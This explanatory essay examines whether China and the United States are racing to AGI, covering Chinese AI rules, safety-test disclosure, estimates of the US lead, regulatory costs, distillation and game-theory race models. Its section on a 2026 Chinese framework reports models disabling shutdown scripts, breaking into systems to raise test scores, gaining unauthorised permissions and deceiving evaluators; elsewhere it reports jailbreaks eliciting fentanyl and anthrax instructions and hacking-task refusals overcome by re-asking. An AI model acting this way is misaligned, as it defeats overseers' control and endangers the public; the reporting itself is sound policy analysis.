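R. David Edelman said on the podcast that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he thinks it is used more to justify policies after the fact. But he also said that American developers are chasing the prize, while the Chinese government and its developers are chasing applications. If he is right, China is racing hard, but mostly to put AI to use.

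### What would settle the question

Public plans are a poor guide to a secret project, and Beijing could change its mind without announcing it. How it allocates its best chips and researchers would be better evidence. If officials took scarce chips from several companies and gave them to one AGI project, stopped leading researchers from publishing, and ordered DeepSeek to keep its weights private, that would be strong evidence that China is racing. Any one of these steps alone could have another explanation. An internal order with a deadline for AGI would be conclusive, but outsiders would probably learn of one only through a leak or espionage.

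The evidence that China is not racing would be much stronger if it had plenty of chips and still spread them among factories, hospitals and competing developers, because a chip shortage could no longer explain that choice. This may be at least partly testable within a few years. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. But Chinese factories still struggle to make enough of the most advanced chips. More chips would also make it easier for Beijing to start a race later, so its current restraint, if it is restraint, offers limited reassurance.

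### Registration, labels and companions

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators finished the rules and worked through the first approvals. These approvals were essentially licences, but the system has since become more like registration. Companies must still run a battery of tests and submit the results.

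So Beijing slowed its own developers while they were trying to catch up with OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China always puts speed first. Its later shift towards registration could reflect fear of falling behind, or regulators may have learned from the first approvals what to look for and become able to work faster. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* mentions an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of Trivium of 3,739 generative AI tools in the official registry, far more than officials could easily examine one by one.

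Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political content and social issues. China already censors the internet, and the tests extend that censorship to AI. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party can therefore get its developer into trouble even if the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

A national standard also covers training data. Companies are supposed to have procedures to keep out personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works, among other things. CSET, a research centre, says in the introduction to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China. If competition does weaken the standard, it is competition among Chinese companies, which would continue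 even if the United States stopped racing.

Companies must also label AI-generated content. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, penalised three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for breaking the labelling rules. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists the safety of such services among the national standards committee's priorities for 2026, along with AI agents.

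These rules mostly target the services people use. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, found that China's binding rules do not require frontier developers to assess or publish risks based on what their models can do (reported in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). A company building a model for its own researchers could face few of these obligations even if the model was dangerous.

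That may be changing for agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

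China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. Colville describes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* how Zhipu removed a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A Chinese regulator may therefore know more about an accident than an American one would, while the Chinese public knows less.

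### Framework 3.0 and the promised law

In September 2026 TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a broader statement of Chinese thinking about AI risk that updates versions from 2024 and 2025. One sentence in it gives development and safety equal weight, calls innovation and development the "first priority", and makes preventing risk the starting point of governance, so supporters of speed and supporters of caution can both cite it.

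The committee takes loss of control seriously. It warns that models may obtain computer permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions reports that models have disabled shutdown scripts and broken into real systems to improve their test scores. The second example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, although the committee names no company. It also says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress exceed their control.

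This is close to the worry behind Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Beijing rejected. But the committee also has concerns that he would not call AI safety. It lists foreign export controls as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The list also includes threats to national ideology and damage to cultural diversity, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. American and Chinese officials could agree that AI safety matters and still want very different rules.

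OhmyNews also describes the practical measures, including five levels of risk and a "sandbox" in which companies can try new products under supervision and sometimes avoid liability. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person would approve its riskiest actions, and its operator would cancel its credentials when retiring the agent.

None of this has the force of law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the framework is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. That gives Chinese companies more reason to follow it than they would have with a purely voluntary code. But it doesn't give regulators the power to stop the training or release of a dangerous model.

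Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. Such a law could close the gap if it applied to training and internal use as well as public services, but the announcement alone doesn't show that it will.

China's system for testing frontier models is also less developed than its many rules might suggest. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, but in June 2025 it mainly represented China in international talks and did not seem set up to test models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). CAICT, a state research institute, does run safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*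 says the institute has invited companies to register for them.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results by launch. A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific subject, such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, so a general statement that the company had tested the model did not count.

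The figure measures what companies publish, and they may run more tests in private. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that published test results for its flagship but not for nine smaller versions would score 10%. The report has no comparable count for American companies, so it can't show how far behind them Chinese companies are.

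SemiAnalysis found that, by mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. In the Future of Life Institute's index the previous December, the three Chinese companies all received grades in the D range, and none of the eight companies scored above a C. But the institute said China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

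Some Chinese models also had weak safeguards. In December 2025 Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that researchers at the China Media Project had easily obtained instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. They used a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier and OpenAI had long since blocked. The test was informal, but it shows how a heavily regulated model can still be unsafe if regulators and developers concentrate on political content. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control stagnated.

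Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter and considered existing rules burdensome. Several people at the Shanghai conference blamed American chip controls, saying that developers with little computing power test less thoroughly. The people making this argument have an obvious interest in ending the controls, but testing does use computing power, and a company with too few chips may prefer to use them for training.

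In the autumn, several of these companies became more careful. Tencent left material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems out of the training data for its Hy4 model, which it released on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company would release the weights later, with a safety report. Thorbecke says that Tencent's 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, is the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks.

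Thorbecke gives other examples. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added safeguards and kept its more powerful model closed. Keeping the model closed is weak evidence of caution, since other Chinese developers had told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons.

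These changes came during fierce competition, which counts against the idea that a race must push safety standards down. In Tencent's own tests, Hy4 beat models from Zhipu and DeepSeek on every task, so the limits on its training don't seem to have made it uncompetitive. The companies may have been responding to the Hugging Face attack, to pressure at home or to the prospect of a new law. Foreign customers may matter too, because Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Cancelling a release after a bad test result would be better evidence of commitment than publishing a good result, but Thorbecke doesn't mention any Chinese developer doing so.

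## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Chinese rules delayed Chinese models for months in 2023, and American supporters of speed fear that American rules would do the same to American models. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether dropping rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He argues that dropping them makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the added speed improves national security more than the missing safeguards harm it.

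Abiri rejects all three. His argument is stronger on the burden of rules than on the US lead, which has lasted longer than his figures suggest.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These gaps are poor measures of how far ahead the United States is, because an exam gap shrinks automatically as both models approach full marks, and nobody can convert a leaderboard gap of a few percent into months.

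Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* cites the 2026 edition of the index for an American lead of "just 2.7 percent" in March 2026 and calls this a narrowing. That lead is smaller than in early 2024 but larger than the 1.7% of February 2025, if the two editions used the same leaderboard.

Other researchers measure the lead in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The group's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

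The lag of open models differs from China's lag behind the United States, because Epoch's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The difference mattered little last spring, because Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus. It will matter more if other Chinese developers follow Alibaba and keep their strongest models closed, because open models would then fall further behind even if China's lag did not grow.

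Epoch's direct comparison of the two countries puts Chinese models about seven months behind on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article would add two months because Epoch counts from a model's release, and American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

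Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower skill, hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave two open Chinese models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. In the networks, where a model must carry out a long attack alone, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The networks had no human defenders, and the institute says its results can't be used to judge how far behind China is on anything other than hacking.

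Developers' own claims are less cautious. Moonshot said Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but according to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind them in hacking.

All of these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago an American model was as good as a Chinese model is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government deciding whether it can accept a delay needs the forward-looking gap, but that is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

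American developers have stayed ahead for years, which counts against Abiri, but they haven't been able to keep any particular ability to themselves for long, which supports him. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

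This counts against the argument that deregulation would give the United States a lasting advantage. If the follower tends to return to about six months behind, any extra lead gained by dropping a rule will soon fade. Anthropic thinks the lead can grow, and that the United States and its allies could lock in 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. Even on this account, the longer lead would come from those measures, not from dropping safety rules.

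It is also unclear how long a lead the United States would need before Washington accepted giving up some of it for safety rules. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in the capital how far ahead was far enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead would ever be enough for them, they will consider any loss too large, and measuring it more precisely won't change their minds.

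### How much rules slow developers down

Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, a confusing name because the people he criticises think the drag is high. Whether a safety rule would cost the United States its lead depends mostly on which rule it is.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the lightest kind of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered bills that would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He guessed that testing would cost a large company $25 million because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion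 to train, so testing would add about a thousandth to that cost.

People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for rules that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If American developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, a 2% cost reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

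Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, losing 2% means a delay of three to six days. The weakest part of the estimate is the 1%, which comes from informal conversations. The estimate also treats delay as a financial expense, but a company waiting for an official's signature can't always make up the time by spending more. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, though, the delay would be only a month or two.

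His estimate doesn't cover every AI law. He thinks Colorado's 2024 act, which regulates schools, employers and others that use AI to make decisions, could do more damage, because it might put small organisations off using AI at all. That would hurt the United States in the adoption race but do little to slow the training of frontier models, so the act is a bad example to use in arguing that safety rules will let China reach AGI first.

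Other industries provide some evidence about heavier rules, though it points in different directions:

- The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, in a study Abiri cites. In a survey, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan.
- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. Among other changes, drug companies began paying fees that helped fund the reviews.
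- Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision in a "sandbox". It authorised those firms 40% faster than usual, and they also found it easier to raise money.

Abiri takes the drug reviews and the sandbox as signs that good rules needn't slow anyone down. The sandbox result may partly reflect which firms were admitted, since a regulator is likely to pick promising ones. The drug figures show that a well-funded agency with fixed deadlines can work much faster, but a 9.9-month wait is still longer than most estimates of the American lead. A drug company with years of patent protection can tolerate that delay, whereas an AI developer that waited ten months for each release would be selling models that its rivals had already matched.

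China offers a closer comparison. Its regulators held back several models in 2023, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which waited about six months. Abiri says most leading Chinese models were later approved in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A new licensing system may therefore cause most of its delays in its first year.

Abiri finds his most hopeful evidence in environmental law. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that the savings can partly or fully offset the cost of complying. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

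The review is good evidence that rules don't usually ruin an industry, but weaker evidence about a race measured in months. A factory owner can recover the cost of a cleaner process over many years, while even a small effect may be too large for a developer who is six months ahead. Rules also encourage innovation in whatever they reward. Pollution limits led to cleaner technology, so AI safety rules might lead to better safeguards, which would be useful but wouldn't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner.

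The largest estimate in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions that state laws slow adoption and that adoption raises productivity. If state laws barely affect how quickly businesses adopt AI, more than nine-tenths of the savings disappear.

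CCIA's figure also covers state AI laws of every kind and does not measure how much a testing requirement delays a frontier model. The $600 billion estimate could be correct even if safety tests for the largest developers cost little.

### The cost in months

David Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). If so, it matters how many months a given rule would take off that lead. In an illustrative example with invented round numbers, American developers start six months ahead, and a rule applies to them but not to their Chinese rivals.

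A rule requiring a single 30-day test before release would reduce a six-month American lead to five months. The delays needn't add up over successive models, because developers can train the next model while testers examine the finished one. A rule that slows research itself would keep reducing the lead for as long as it lasts. Over two years, a 2% slowdown would set American developers back about half a month, while a 25% slowdown would set them back six months and eliminate the lead.

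This assumes that Chinese developers keep the same pace whatever happens in the United States. In the last column of the table, any American delay instead delays them by half as long.

| Rule | Lead after two years if Chinese developers copy nothing | Lead after two years if half the delay reaches China |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 6 months | 6 months |
| One 30-day test before release | 5 months | 5.5 months |
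| Research slowed by 2% | about 5.5 months | about 5.75 months |
| Research slowed by 25% | none | 3 months |

The testing and reporting rules that Alexander considered belong near the 2% row or below it. A new licensing system like China's in 2023 would cause a one-off delay of three to six months, which could use up most of the lead. Both sides use "regulation" to mean both light and heavy rules, which may be why they disagree so much about how much it would reduce the lead.

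A rule that halved American developers' computing power could shorten their lead over Chinese developers by only about three months, though it would also hurt their sales. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months.

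### When the follower copies

The same estimate puts the computing advantage at 13 months, but Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. IFP says distillation makes up about half of the difference. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. It also describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. But the experiment covered only one small model and one test, and ChinaTalk admits that the evidence behind IFP's estimate is scarce.

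ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. A follower can learn from a leader without distilling anything. It can buy last year's training data at a fraction of the original price, read about methods that worked, hire people who know them or steal secrets. Sometimes it only needs to know which direction to take. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't appeared.

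Delaying American models would also slow Chinese developers who copy them, so copying reduces the effect of a delay on the American lead. Suppose that copying puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and that American developers hold back every new model for an extra six months of testing. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the countries might hardly change. Limits on research or computing power are riskier, and ChinaTalk expects them to erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

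But Chinese progress wouldn't stop. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese developers have made innovations of their own. The *Global Times* mocks the idea, asking why American companies don't just lie down and go to sleep if that would stop China. It has a point about long pauses, because a follower that has caught up by copying still has its own researchers to make further progress.

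Some Chinese developers are also trying to depend less on other developers' models. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil such models, because distillation could only help it catch up, not overtake. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. An American slowdown would slow a company like that less than one that distils American models.

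American developers are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says its new defences have so far reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but each month of American delay would then shorten it by closer to a full month. People who want to block copying are often allied with people who argue that the United States can safely slow down because China copies its models, but the better the blocking works, the weaker that argument becomes. A longer lead may well be worth that drawback, but the full benefit of blocking copying can't be counted together with the full benefit of China's reliance on it.

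### Whether speed makes a country safer

A rule may make the United States safer even if it sets the country back a month. Abiri's opponents reply that the stronger side deters attack, so a month of extra strength also protects the country. Abiri grants that giving up rules might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

According to AISI, the lead gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar power. Safeguards on open models are easy to remove, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again. A rule that cuts the lead by a month could give defenders a month less to fix weaknesses.

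Defenders lose nothing from a delay for testing if they can use the new model while officials test it. The time they have depends on the size of the American lead, not on how fast both countries advance. If American developers speed up and Chinese developers keep pace behind them, defenders get the same few months to deal with a more dangerous model. This is the best form of the argument in Business Standard that American rules could improve American security by slowing Beijing's access to advanced AI.

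Abiri's argument covers three kinds of danger, and it is uneven. He begins with disinformation, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. He wants laws that make companies attach a record of where an image came from, explain how their algorithms spread content, and pay for harm they could have foreseen. These laws might help, but a foreign propagandist with an open model can leave out the record. They are also mostly rules for social media platforms, and have little bearing on how quickly anyone builds a frontier model.

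He is more persuasive on biological weapons. A model that could guide a small group through making a virus would threaten Americans whether it was American or Chinese, and building it first would not protect them. He mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA as one safeguard. The companies that make DNA would do the screening, so it would not slow AI developers. He also wants developers to assess their models for such risks, which is the kind of rule that Alexander estimated would cost little.

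The last danger is losing control of AGI. People disagree about how much delay they would accept to avoid that because they expect different things from AGI, and better estimates of how much rules would slow development won't settle that disagreement.

Some safety rules could protect the lead. Alexander points out that rules pressing developers to secure their models would keep out Chinese spies as well as stop a dangerous AI from escaping. He also fears that a small disaster would lead to panicked laws far stricter than any now proposed, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation. These benefits are speculative, but if his cost estimate is roughly right, they don't have to be large to outweigh the cost.

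### What data would settle the question

Developers could measure the burden of a rule. For each model, they know when training and testing ended, when they released it and what they were waiting for in between. A regulator could collect this information in confidence, along with the staff time and computing power spent on compliance. If the time between training and release grew after a rule took effect, and grew more for developers the rule covered than for those it exempted, the rule was probably responsible. If testing usually finished while the company was still waiting for chips or preparing a launch, the rule caused little or no delay.

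Measuring the lead better would require private tests that no model could have seen in training, run every few months on the best models from both countries. The tests would have to cover models that American developers use internally but haven't released. Otherwise, a rule that only delayed releases would appear to have shrunk the lead.

A test of how much China depends on copying is already under way. If distillation saves Chinese developers about six months and Anthropic's defences keep working, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If the models don't fall behind, Chinese developers need American models less than IFP thinks, and the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad will make the result harder to interpret, since they could also hold Chinese developers back. ByteDance may be a useful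 comparison, because it faces the same chip limits as its Chinese rivals but says it has given up distillation.

The security benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the disasters that rules prevented. But developers could record how often a required test found a serious problem and whether they fixed it before release. If a test changed nothing over several years, it would be hard to defend even at 2%. Almost anyone would accept a month's delay for a test that regularly caught models able to help with a biological weapon.

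## What formal models say about competition and safety

To study how competition affects safety, economists and political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They make a few assumptions about the competitors and work out what each would do. No race to AGI has finished yet, so researchers can't check these models against past cases. The models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

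### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

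A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's best choice follows in five steps:

1. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ.
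2. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI would work.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e.
4. The follower stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
5. The leader wants the safest AI that still wins, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

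Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower's payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 if it stays behind and slightly less than 0.3 if it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.36 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would cut its safety level and win.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
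|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | none |

Supporters of keeping the lead can note that doubling it removes the danger in the last row, while opponents of racing can note that less enmity also makes the leader safer. A policy that increases both the lead and enmity could leave the leader no safer. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. The model gives little support to people who put speed first, because capability is fixed in it and a team can go faster only by taking fewer precautions.

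This model divides the leader's lead by the time that total safety would take. If total safety took a year, a six-month lead would count as 0.5. If it took three months, the same lead would count as 2, and the leader would take every precaution however hostile its rival was. A leader six months ahead therefore has no reason to cut corners if full precautions take little time. But the testing and reporting rules whose cost Scott Alexander estimated don't provide total safety, and nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe.

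### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know less about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
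| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Merging the American teams into a single project would be consistent with that advice, but it would still leave two hostile teams if China had its own project.

A more surprising finding is that information about capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When every team knows every capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. In some cases, however, such as when enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

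This result seems to weaken the case for the outside evaluators Amodei wants and the inspections a treaty would need. The model's main weakness is its assumption that the highest score always wins, which means a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number for "decisiveness", which measures how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55% of the time, and at 6 it wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model gives the same Δ/e formula.

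More decisive races are usually more dangerous because countries gain more by cutting corners. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, which in the model's main example means a decisiveness above 6. Countries compete less when they discover a large gap between them. They compete harder when they discover they are close, but then they give up less safety if luck matters.

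The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper's historical cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are a weak test of it.

Transparency therefore looks better in this model than in the original, which supports both Amodei's position and the case for a treaty. But openness could still be harmful in a very decisive race, the kind expected by people who think the first AGI will bring lasting dominance.

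### Dangerous followers

In the basic model, the follower threatens to cut corners but ends up staying back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a case in which the follower does take the risk. In its model, two countries can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

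That is a serious problem for a strategy of keeping the lead. If China is six to nine months behind, it could be close enough to try to catch up, and American caution wouldn't prevent a Chinese accident. A lead too long for China to close might discourage it from trying, and so might less hostility.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a race game made more unsafe choices. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. In the game, taking a risk could harm only the player who took it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which an unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more per round than a safe one, whatever the rival does. The player who makes more progress wins 100 points, but each unsafe choice a player makes raises their risk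 of a setback.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can backfire. Suppose a weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so neither country will use it. If researchers halve that risk and both countries then decide to use the weapon, the overall risk rises from zero to at least 10%. This complicates Rendall and colleagues' proposal that countries share solutions to the alignment problem, because sharing a partial solution could encourage both countries to build something they would not otherwise have built. If they were going to build it anyway, sharing would still make them safer.

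In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a deal in which the leading country shares other discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous technology. Both countries would keep the deal out of self-interest, but when the prize for winning is high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### When a rule does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the best theoretical argument against some safety rules. Developers in the model either take precautions or ignore them. Those who ignore them work faster, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

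Suppose careless developers work v times as fast as careful ones but have a probability p of losing what they win, and the prize for finishing a short race is very large. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive v times as fast, but developers keep them only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore gain from carelessness when v(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/v. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast, they gain as long as the risk of loss is below 33%.

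An individual developer has another reason to be careless, because it can take the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it. Carelessness therefore spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% at the same speed.

A rule helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because developers would all be better off taking precautions but would not keep taking them without a rule. Above 78%, they take precautions without one. Below 33%, the rule delays the benefits of AI and leaves developers worse off.

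Putting speed first makes sense in that last range, but the model counts only the developers' gains and losses, which is a strange way to judge a catastrophe. Han and colleagues find the same limits when competitors share the harm of a setback, but they still don't count harm to the public. Investors might accept a one-in-three chance that a product fails, but hardly anyone would accept the same chance of a disaster that kills bystanders. The result is therefore a reasonable warning against heavy rules for ordinary AI products, but it has little bearing on systems that could escape human control.

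### Whether rivals can stop

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In the model, safety slows progress, so each country reduces safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, which is the main reason to hold back. It also implies that a joint slowdown can leave both countries as secure as before. If the multiple is 1 and the countries are equally capable, each has a security of zero no matter how fast they both advance.

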